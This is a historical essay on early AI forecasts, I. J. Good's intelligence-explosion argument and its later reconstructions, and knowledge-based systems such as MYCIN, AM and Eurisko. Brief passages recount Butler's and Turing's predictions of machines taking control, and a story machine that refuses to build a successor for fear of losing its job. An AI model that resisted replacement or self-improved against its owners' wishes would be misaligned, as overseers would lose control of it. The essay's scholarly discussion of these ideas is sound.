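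Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, wrote the Logic Theorist with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the logical foundations of mathematics. In a 1957 talk, Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no year for this, but he made narrower forecasts that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and a computer would write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, thinks the talk as a whole implies very general machines within a few decades.

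Chess mattered to the founders because many of them thought it would teach them about intelligence in general. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the first researchers expected a few principles to underlie all intelligent behaviour. If so, anyone who found those principles in chess could apply them to everything else. The founders already had evidence against this, since many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at other things and many brilliant people play chess badly. Researchers also knew that they did not understand human thinking, but according to a history by Harvey Newquist, most expected to solve that problem within a few years. Both hopes were about the science of the mind and did not require technology in general to be speeding up.

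In 1960 Simon made his most quoted forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People who quote it usually leave out the rest of the passage, which Muehlhauser reproduces. Simon was asking what jobs people would have in 1980, and he answered with the economic principle of comparative advantage. If a machine does bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast, a firm with too few machines for all the work gets the most done by using the machines for bookkeeping and having people dig, although the machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical environments, in face-to-face services and in some problem solving that follows no set procedure.

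Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting general machine intelligence. The economics doesn't settle this, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon's inclusion of open-ended problem solving is better evidence, since it suggests he expected machines to remain relatively weak there. The context clearly changes how to read his picture of society, in which people still go to work, but it matters less for his claims about what machines would be technically able to do.

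Minsky was also optimistic, writing in 1961, aged 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In a panel discussion published around the same time, he pointed out that the IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, was solving problems ten times as hard as it had two or three years earlier. The hardware was the same, so the improvement had come from better programs. He doubted that a 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. If Minsky was anywhere near right about the 704, the arrival date of general machine intelligence hardly depended on computer speed.

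By 1967 he was more confident, and expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". He spoke of a new technological revolution, but his evidence was again a list of programs that played games, learned to play games, did abstract mathematics and handled ordinary language.

In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people should set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. He took his date for machine intelligence from an Air Force study group, which estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

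### Shannon's exponential

Shannon, unlike the others, argued explicitly from technological progress. In 1963 he wrote that people tend to extrapolate along a straight line, "whereas science and technology tend to grow at an exponential rate", so their prophecies are usually far too conservative. For example, if a quantity doubles from 1 to 2 in ten years, a straight line through those two points reaches 5 after forty years, while the exponential reaches 16. Shannon added that forecasters also miss sudden changes of kind, as when they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

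In the same article, Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all, because it was so difficult to program anything general. He put the number of nerve cells in the brain at ten billion (later counts give 86 billion), while simulated networks had at most a few thousand. Even with ten billion components, he wrote, engineers would not know how to connect them. In 1961 he had said that much smaller circuits were almost certain to arrive within a decade, but he thought that rapid growth in hardware would leave the main problem unsolved.

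The forecasts can be sorted by the reasons behind them.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason | Role of technological progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | About 2000, for a five-minute conversation | Storage needed and time to write the program | Engineers would enlarge storage |
| Simon, 1957 | "Visible future"; ten years for chess | Existing programs | Programs would improve rapidly |
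| Simon, 1960 | Twenty years for any human work | Existing programs | No measured trend |
| Licklider, 1960 | Not before 1980 | A study group's estimate | None stated |
| Minsky, 1961 | Possibly within his lifetime | Better programs on the same computer | Progress in programming |
| Shannon, 1963 | A long way off, if ever | Difficulty of general programming | Exponential, but not sufficient |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation | Existing programs | A "technological revolution", with no rate |

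Most of these men assumed progress of some kind, as almost any forecaster must. None of them calculated a date from a measured trend in technology, and the only one who stated a growth law was also the most sceptical. I. J. Good, who in 1962 guessed a date of 1978, was more specific than any of them about the intelligence explosion that might follow.

The list probably makes the early field look more optimistic than it was. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not discuss the pace of progress, and he suspects that optimists were keener than sceptics to write about it. In the 1961 discussion, McCarthy complained that John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, had a "static" picture based on existing computers. Pierce remained unconvinced, and when Minsky bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked whether he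 would live to see it.

### The Life article

Perhaps the most extreme forecast attributed to a founder appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, when Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in "three to eight years". It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months and have incalculable powers a few months later. According to Darrach, other researchers said it would take fifteen years but agreed that the machine could compress centuries of progress in science, education and the arts. If he reported them correctly, they were making the effect claim.

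There are good reasons to doubt Darrach's report. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotation, and later said that Darrach had made it up. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey, the robot at the centre of the article, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. The article misspells the robot's name and calls Turing "Ronald". It also claims that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, though it could barely get along a straight corridor.

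The denials came from people whom the article had embarrassed, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. Minsky also recalled believing at the time that an intelligent machine would take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of him saying so is from 1981. Historians therefore have no reliable evidence of his exact view in 1970. His own words from 1967 were "within a generation", which is a much longer wait than three to eight years.

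### What other experts expected

Long-range forecasting was respectable when the *Life* article appeared. *Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) described planners across much of the world as looking further ahead and replacing intuitive gambles with careful analysis. Olaf Helmer worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and had helped to develop the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, they see a summary of the group's answers, with some of the reasons, and may revise their own.

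In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method to survey 82 people, mostly engineers, scientists, mathematicians and economists, with a few writers, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. For each possible development, respondents gave the year by which they thought it had an even chance of happening.

The automation panel's final estimate of when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150 was 1990, with half the answers between 1984 and 2000. The panel had first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers then substituted the IQ test, and the median estimate was 1995, with half the answers between 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions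 printed in English, perhaps with diagrams.

The experts appeared to converge on a date partly because the question had become easier. The Delphi method also encourages convergence, since the feedback exerts what Gordon and Helmer call mild, anonymous social pressure. The science panel considered the original question too, and the majority thought computers would not become the most significant intelligence for decades, if ever.

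This study's organisers did appeal to accelerating technology. They told the science panel it was "easy to observe" that the pace of innovation had been steadily increasing and that inventions were reaching use sooner. One respondent disagreed, writing that technology was changing no faster than it had over the previous hundred years. The organisers cited the acceleration to explain why unforeseen inventions might matter within fifty years, not to predict when a thinking machine would be built.

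RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of the study's predictions came true, such as the one about artificial organs. The forecast about IQ tests did not come true, since no machine in 1990 could take a whole printed test and score 150.

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said later. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022, or about 2014 if the middle group's answers were evenly spread. Michie apparently did not ask how confident the respondents were.

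Even after sixteen years of AI research, roughly a quarter of these specialists shared Simon's twenty-year forecast, while a larger group expected to wait more than half a century. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a Delphi study of AI experts, starts from the premise that machines were "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought.

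### Dreyfus and the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus challenged the founders' main kind of evidence. In his 1965 RAND paper, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", he observed that research on games, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had all met early success and then unexpected difficulty. The founders treated their programs as first steps on a continuous path to human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that, by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the Moon. Climbing does bring the man closer, but it can never get him there, so his rate of progress can't be used to predict when anyone will land.

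Dreyfus also explained why he thought AI was in the climber's position. People often notice what matters in a chess position without consciously checking everything else, and they use context to understand an ambiguous sentence. Programs had to search through the possibilities, which multiply quickly. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30⁴ = 810,000 possible sequences of four moves, counting each player's moves separately, and about 590 trillion sequences of ten. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead, because two more moves multiply the work by 900. Programs can rule out many sequences without examining them, but this at best roughly doubles the gain. An early program could therefore do well on a small problem and fail on a larger one of the same kind.

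Most AI researchers ignored or dismissed Dreyfus. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, answered him with a paper subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". In 1967 an MIT chess program beat Dreyfus, who had written scornfully about earlier programs, and his opponents enjoyed it. The game was evidence against his low opinion of computer chess, but it did not answer his main objection, because winning at chess was one more success at a single task. Computers eventually became chess champions largely by searching, and the champion program of 1997 could only play chess.

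Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s and that those who replied often misrepresented him. Dreyfus's loose wording made this easier, because he often said that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Armstrong and colleagues also call his work very prescient, and think it might have improved AI research if he had been less antagonistic. By all reasonable measures, they add, the Dartmouth forecasts should have been more reliable than an outsider's, but expertise in building programs evidently did not include the ability to predict how far they would progress.

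His objection also applies to forecasts that extend a trend in computing or test scores, since the trend may not lead to general machine intelligence either.

### The setbacks of 1966 to 1973

Translation was one of the fields where Dreyfus had seen progress stall. RAND's science panel had expected automatic translators between 1971 and 1975. Shannon was less hopeful. He wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require a program to have some primitive notion of meaning, and called this a formidable step. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, the sceptic of the 1961 discussion, advised the American agencies that funded the research. In 1966 it found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. According to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the US government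 then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

Neural networks, which imitate the brain's connected cells, lost support after Minsky and Papert published proofs in 1969 that simple versions could not do certain tasks. In Britain, the research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI as a whole. He concluded in his 1973 report that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and he put much of the blame on the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program must search. He was especially struck by letters from respected scientists who still foresaw an "all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base" in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. The British government ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

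ALPAC and Lighthill judged the results of existing programs, so their findings were strong evidence against forecasts that relied on those programs. The findings did not show how long a different approach would take. Historians disagree about how severe the slump was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, says the promise of applications sustained overall funding through the 1970s, and he dates a boom from about 1975.

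Expectations of general machine intelligence nevertheless fell. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he was a first-year student in 1974. When he joined it a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs that would take "five to 500 years".

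After that, few researchers published forecasts with dates. In a collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three individual predictions of general machine intelligence were published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. None of the founders had used that method, so the failure of their forecasts had not tested it.

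## How did Good argue for an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on early computer designs, and his predicted dates for machine intelligence were about as early as those of AI's founders. But his best-known argument is about what would happen after someone built a sufficiently intelligent machine, so it could be sound even if all his dates were wrong. Parts of the argument are older than electronic computers.

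### Forerunners

In 1847 R. Thornton, the American editor of a religious periodical, complained that a new mechanical calculator would harm schoolchildren by sparing them mental effort. He then wondered, mostly in jest, whether improved versions might work out how to fix their own defects and go on to produce ideas beyond human understanding, but he gave no reason to expect this.

In his 1863 article "Darwin among the Machines", the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world, and he recommended destroying them all. lukeprog (2012) quotes the article in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writings on the subject. In Butler's account, human inventors improve the machines by giving them more power and more self-regulation every day, and the takeover happens over "the course of ages".

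In a 1951 talk, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He expected them to take control at some stage, and he mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon*, so he knew of at least one forerunner. Turing's machines improve by learning and conversation, but they do not design new machines.

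Von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in lectures from 1949, which lukeprog also quotes. He considered automata that build other automata. Those below a critical size can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex and more capable successors, and the process can become "explosive". Good later used both "critical size" and "explosion", but the lectures were not in print until 1966, and both terms were familiar from nuclear physics. The shared wording is weak evidence that Good got the idea from von Neumann.

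### Four texts and four dates

In a 1951 book review, Good suggested that a machine would probably overtake people once it could do its own programming. He said more about this in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which was mostly about networks of artificial nerve cells. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that someone would succeed within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

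Good put the number of nerve cells in the human cortex at about five billion, which is a lot to imitate. But he thought electronic parts might be a million times as fast as nerve cells within ten years, as well as small and cheap, and that engineers could choose their designs intelligently, whereas evolution had worked blindly. Progress in electronics therefore influenced his estimate of 20 years, but he did not calculate the estimate from it.

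Good argued that once people had a capable enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and nobody would need to work. Good thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and he wanted the machines to aim to serve people.

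Good had a second reason to expect a sudden change. He suspected that no artificial brain would be much use until it was close to a critical size, so the world might pass very quickly from having no good machines to having many excellent ones, even if no machine ever designed another. He concluded that research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

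*The Scientist Speculates* (Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith, 1962) collected "partly-baked ideas" from many contributors, with Minsky and Michie among its advisers. In his essay for the book, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) compared the costs of the steps toward a superhuman machine. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a baby would probably cost many times more, but spending a small percentage more would then produce "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

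Good thought the result would be "an explosive development in science", far faster than any before. Medicine, for example, would make major advances every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

In his 1962 essay, Good expected work on AI to expand exponentially for about eight years because programmers could now change a program in minutes instead of weeks. But he did not derive the date 1978 from this growth, and he wrote that it was hard to see where the growth would stop.

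Good's most famous paper appeared in a volume with a 1965 copyright, according to the university record of his reprint, though some bibliographies date it to 1966. In the paper, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser found that by 1970 Good's estimated date was "c. 1994 ± 10".

Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and used their history to predict the future. This is the closest Good came to predicting a date. But a generation of computers is a kind of design and has no fixed length, so counting generations does not give a year.

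| Text | Forecast | What the explosion would change |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A useful artificial brain in 13 to 30 years | All of science and technology |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | Science, at a pace without precedent |
| Good, 1965 | By 2000, more likely than not | The intelligence of machines, and through it society |
| Good, 1970 | 1984 to 2004 | As in 1965, with more stress on the dangers |

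Good clearly postponed his forecast only once, in 1970, when his central date was 16 years later than it had been in 1962. His 1965 forecast set only an outer limit, so it was compatible with still expecting the machine in 1978. In one respect he had become more confident by 1965, since he now gave better than even odds for a period of about 36 years, where in 1959 he had given them for a hundred.

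The effect he predicted also changed. In 1959 and 1962, Good predicted that a machine that designs machines would set off an explosion in science, which is a version of the effect claim. In 1965, he predicted an explosion in the intelligence of the machines, which is the feedback claim, with the transformation of society following from it. That transformation could be slow, though, because medicine, for example, might still have to wait years for clinical trial results even as machines designed ever better machines. In a note after the 1962 essay, one of Good's fellow editors similarly objected that some problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress.

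### What the machine would need to know

Most of the 1965 paper is about the brain, memory and meaning. Good thought that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without first learning more about how the brain works, how people think, or both. He was less worried about supplying the machine with facts. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine of the 1960s could store that many without much difficulty.

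People had the advantage in recall, the ability to find the right statement among millions from a few clues. Nerve signals travel too slowly for the brain to search its memories one at a time, so it must check many at once, and Good thought the machine would probably have to do the same. He compared recall to searching a library by index terms. An ideal search would return documents in order of probability and stop when the documents found had a combined probability of, say, 95 per cent. Such a search requires probability estimates for combinations of clues that have never occurred before, which Good considered one of the main difficulties.

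Good thought the brain stores meanings because this is economical. Suppose people could express every idea in 100 sentences. A memory that stored sentences would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two ideas, while a memory that stored meanings would need only one. Good admitted that the number 100 was a pure guess, but the argument holds for any large number. The machine would therefore have to handle meanings. He thought a large artificial neural network might learn them through reinforcement, as a child does, so the machine's builders would not have to solve every philosophical problem about meaning first.

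Good's claim about how to build the machine therefore depended mainly on knowledge of how minds work. He would have attached a large information-retrieval system to it, but mainly because this would add little to the total cost. He suspected that the hardest part would be building something as intelligent as an ape. His choice of a neural network has held up much better than his predicted dates. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks, though they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the artificial neurons.

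Good also tried to estimate what the machine would be worth. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes's contribution to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good proposed a value of a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, the project would be worth funding even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But this calculation assumes that the sign is positive, and a one-in-a-billion chance of harm on the same scale would count just as heavily against the project.

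### The argument step by step

The famous paragraph takes up only a few lines of Good's paper. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

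Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky stop quoting just before this condition. Good's argument is simple, but its fourth step does not follow from the third, so it is not the "simple and elegant proof" that an article on Gizmodo calls it.

The first step is a definition, so it cannot show that such a machine is possible. It also compares the machine with one person at a time, but large teams design computers. A machine that surpassed each of a thousand engineers might still be a worse designer than all of them together. Good had a possible answer in his 1962 essay, where he pointed out that machines could exchange information much faster than the members of a human committee and so act as a single machine.

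In the third step, the new machines should be better than the ultraintelligent machine that designs them. Suppose people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Because it is a better designer than they are, its best design should surpass any of theirs, including the machine itself. By the same reasoning, the machine it designs can design a better one, and so on. This assumes that a more intelligent machine is also better at designing machines. Even then, the argument shows only that each machine is better than the last, not how much better.

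The missing premise is that each gain in intelligence makes another of comparable size attainable, for enough rounds to leave people far behind. To see why Good needed it, suppose we could measure intelligence on a scale where percentages make sense, and the first machine scores 1.

| Rounds of redesign | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … % (10% divided by the round number) | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … % (each half the last) |
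|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |

If the gains halve each time, every machine is better than the last, but no machine's score reaches 1.22. If the gain in each round is instead 10 per cent divided by the round number, the score grows without limit, but it takes about 620 rounds to double and about six billion rounds to reach ten. Both cases are consistent with Good's first three steps, but neither looks like an explosion.

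However, the premise does not have to hold for ever to produce an explosion. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were 90 per cent as large as the one before, the score would level off at about 2.65 times its starting value. If each later gain were 99 per cent as large, the score would level off at about 17,000 times its starting value, and people living through that rise would still call it an explosion.

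Good said little in 1965 to support the premise. The engineer B. V. Bowden had argued on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. This argument supports only the first gain in intelligence beyond the human level.

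Good knew that the gains might run out. In the 1962 essay he had considered whether brains above a certain size are too hard to organise, which might explain why people are not much more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that a bigger head would make us top-heavy, and he thought machine intelligence probably had no limit. If it did have one, he thought, the explosion would have to come from specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way past the limit.

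The argument also leaves out how long each round takes. Suppose that every gain is 10 per cent but each round takes twice as long as the one before, starting at one year. Ten rounds then take 1,023 years. Solomonoff added a timetable with his equations of 1985.

None of the four steps requires past progress to have accelerated. Good expected great advances in miniaturisation by 1980, with computers running at a billion pulses per second, but in his argument these advances only made the first machine easier to build.

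### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity* states the argument more carefully, using the grades AI, AI+ and AI++ for human-level, superhuman and vastly superhuman intelligence. Chalmers argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, and that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. He concluded that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" he meant within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, so his conclusion allows a much slower process than the word "explosion" suggests.

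Chalmers's argument for the move from AI to AI+ requires people to create the first AI by an extendible method, one that its users can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children can create human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents cannot use it to produce a cleverer child whenever they like. One of Good's own suggestions may not meet the requirement either. In 1959 he wrote that engineers might be able to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. A machine built that way could be as intelligent as its makers but understand no better than they do how to improve itself.

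To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers supplied a premise missing from Good's argument and called it the proportionality thesis. In the later wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design, so a 10 per cent gain leads to another 10 per cent gain. Chalmers saw that the thesis might fail if returns diminished, with a 10 per cent gain leading to a gain of 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent. He also noted that machines might become better at designing machines without improving in the other abilities that people care about.

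Each step of his argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. Diminishing returns are a different problem, because they would mean that the machines lacked that capacity.

Good knew of a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. That might work for a machine that feared being replaced, but not for one that had no interest in becoming more intelligent or whose owners had forbidden it to do so.

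### Returns on reinvestment

Three years after Chalmers's paper, Yudkowsky asked how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are. If a machine uses its intelligence to get faster hardware or better algorithms, how much more intelligence does it gain, and how much more does it gain by using the added intelligence in the same way?

He illustrated the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to k further neutrons. The number of neutrons grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006 and the number doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

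This separates two quantities that Good did not distinguish, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI. The return determines whether growth continues, and the delay affects its speed. In the table, gains that halve correspond to k = ½, and constant gains correspond to k = 1.

There is a strong case that the return for AI would be below 1. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing to produce a linear improvement in results. Suppose a machine does 1,000 units of work on improving itself and gains the natural logarithm of that amount, 6.908. If it adds the gain to its work and tries again, it gains the logarithm of 1,006.908, or 6.915. The third attempt also yields 6.915, to three decimal places, so reinvesting the gain achieves almost nothing.

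The example's result depends on how the gain feeds back. If the gain multiplied the original 1,000 units instead of adding to them, the machine's capacity would still level off, but at about nine times its starting value. An increase that large in research capacity would be hard to dismiss.

Yudkowsky's reply begins with human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, each step towards modern humans should have taken far longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On the usual dates, each took very roughly two million years. Yudkowsky calls this version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is reasonable evidence that improving intelligence did not become steeply harder for natural selection on the way to human intelligence. It is much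 weaker evidence about engineers or machines, which work differently from natural selection. It also covers only levels of intelligence up to our own, whereas Good's missing premise is about levels above it.

The other half of the reply is that people could not reinvest their gains in their own brains. Farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use the proceeds to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could buy more processors and rewrite its own algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than ours. He is right that this gives machines a kind of feedback that human history lacked. But the return might still not be above 1, because the difficulty of finding better algorithms might grow faster than the machine's ability to find them.

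## What was stored knowledge expected to achieve?

After the setbacks of the early 1970s, many AI researchers gave up looking for general principles of intelligence and started collecting facts. They built knowledge-based systems, programs whose competence comes mainly from facts and rules that people have entered about a subject. While most of the field was retreating to smaller problems, Edward Feigenbaum and a younger Stanford researcher, Douglas Lenat, came to think that storing enough knowledge was also the way to make a machine generally intelligent, which is the means claim in its most literal form.

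### Rules taken from experts

Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started the DENDRAL project at Stanford in 1965. The program worked out the structure of a molecule from its formula and laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) shows how many structures DENDRAL had to consider for one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, as its builders added sources of information.

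| Information added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

The first principles of chemistry ruled out only about a sixth of the remaining possible structures, while specialised rules for reading NMR data ruled out all but one. Feigenbaum took results like this as evidence that specific knowledge matters more than general methods. However, the NMR rules relied on a new laboratory measurement of the molecule, so the last step was partly due to the new data.

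MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended treatments for bacterial infections. One of its rules, in plain English, is:

If the organism is gram-positive (it keeps a certain laboratory dye), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

MYCIN worked backwards from the question of what the organism was. It found every rule that could supply an answer and checked the conditions, either through other rules or by asking the doctor. Suppose the doctor was certain of the dye test and the shape but gave the chains a certainty of only 0.8. MYCIN took the lowest of the three values and multiplied it by the strength of the rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If another rule supported streptococcus with a strength of 0.4, that rule removed 0.4 of the remaining doubt:

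0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.74.

MYCIN's reasoning involved little more than this, and it had about 500 rules. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatments, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent for each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

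If programs with such simple reasoning could match specialists, their performance had to come mostly from their rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this into the "Knowledge Principle", which held that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it contains about that task. They thought 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many useful jobs because the jobs were so narrow. Rules beyond that level mostly covered rare cases.

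The same narrowness made the programs brittle. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, which would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera, although a patient whose dehydration went untreated would probably die long before the course ended.

Connecting many narrow programs did not solve the problem, because each had its own simplifications. A program that schedules work in a factory might represent a milling machine only by its location and its operator. If someone drills a hole through the machine's base plate, a person can see that the machine will still work for large parts but that small ones might fall through. The program can't infer this, because its description of the machine doesn't include a base plate.

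Builders also had trouble getting the rules from the experts. Few experts could list what they knew, so builders usually wrote a poor program, let it make mistakes and had the expert correct them one at a time. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Researchers had hoped that programs would overcome it by learning for themselves, and Lenat had spent the previous decade on two programs meant to do this.

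### AM and Eurisko

Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics. It started with about 100 simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. Under one heuristic, if some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM defined the overlap as a new concept. For example, the factors of 7 form a pair (1 and 7) but those of 6 do not (1, 2, 3 and 6), so AM defined the numbers whose factors form a pair, which are the primes. It then tried adding primes together and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved statement from 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

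Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that Lenat's program AM seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but it then ran out of discoveries. Lenat eventually concluded that AM had benefited from a lucky match between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language he had written it in. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp to define, so a small change to one definition often produces another sensible one. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a slightly more general concept. But AM's definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to those usually produced nonsense.

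AM also had help from Lenat, who recognised its lists of identical symbols as numbers and named them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to explain why it succeeded and then stalled. Haase was kinder, pointing out that most AI projects of the time ended after a handful of examples, whereas Lenat kept returning to his project.

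Lenat's second program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could apply its heuristics to one another and invent better ones. Few programs before it had come so close to recursive self-improvement. Its best-known success came in a tournament for the war game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that most players brought about 20 large ships with one enormous gun each, while Eurisko's fleet had 96 slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost 15 ships and destroyed 5, leaving it with 81 against 15. After a few more rounds the enemy had none. Eurisko won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

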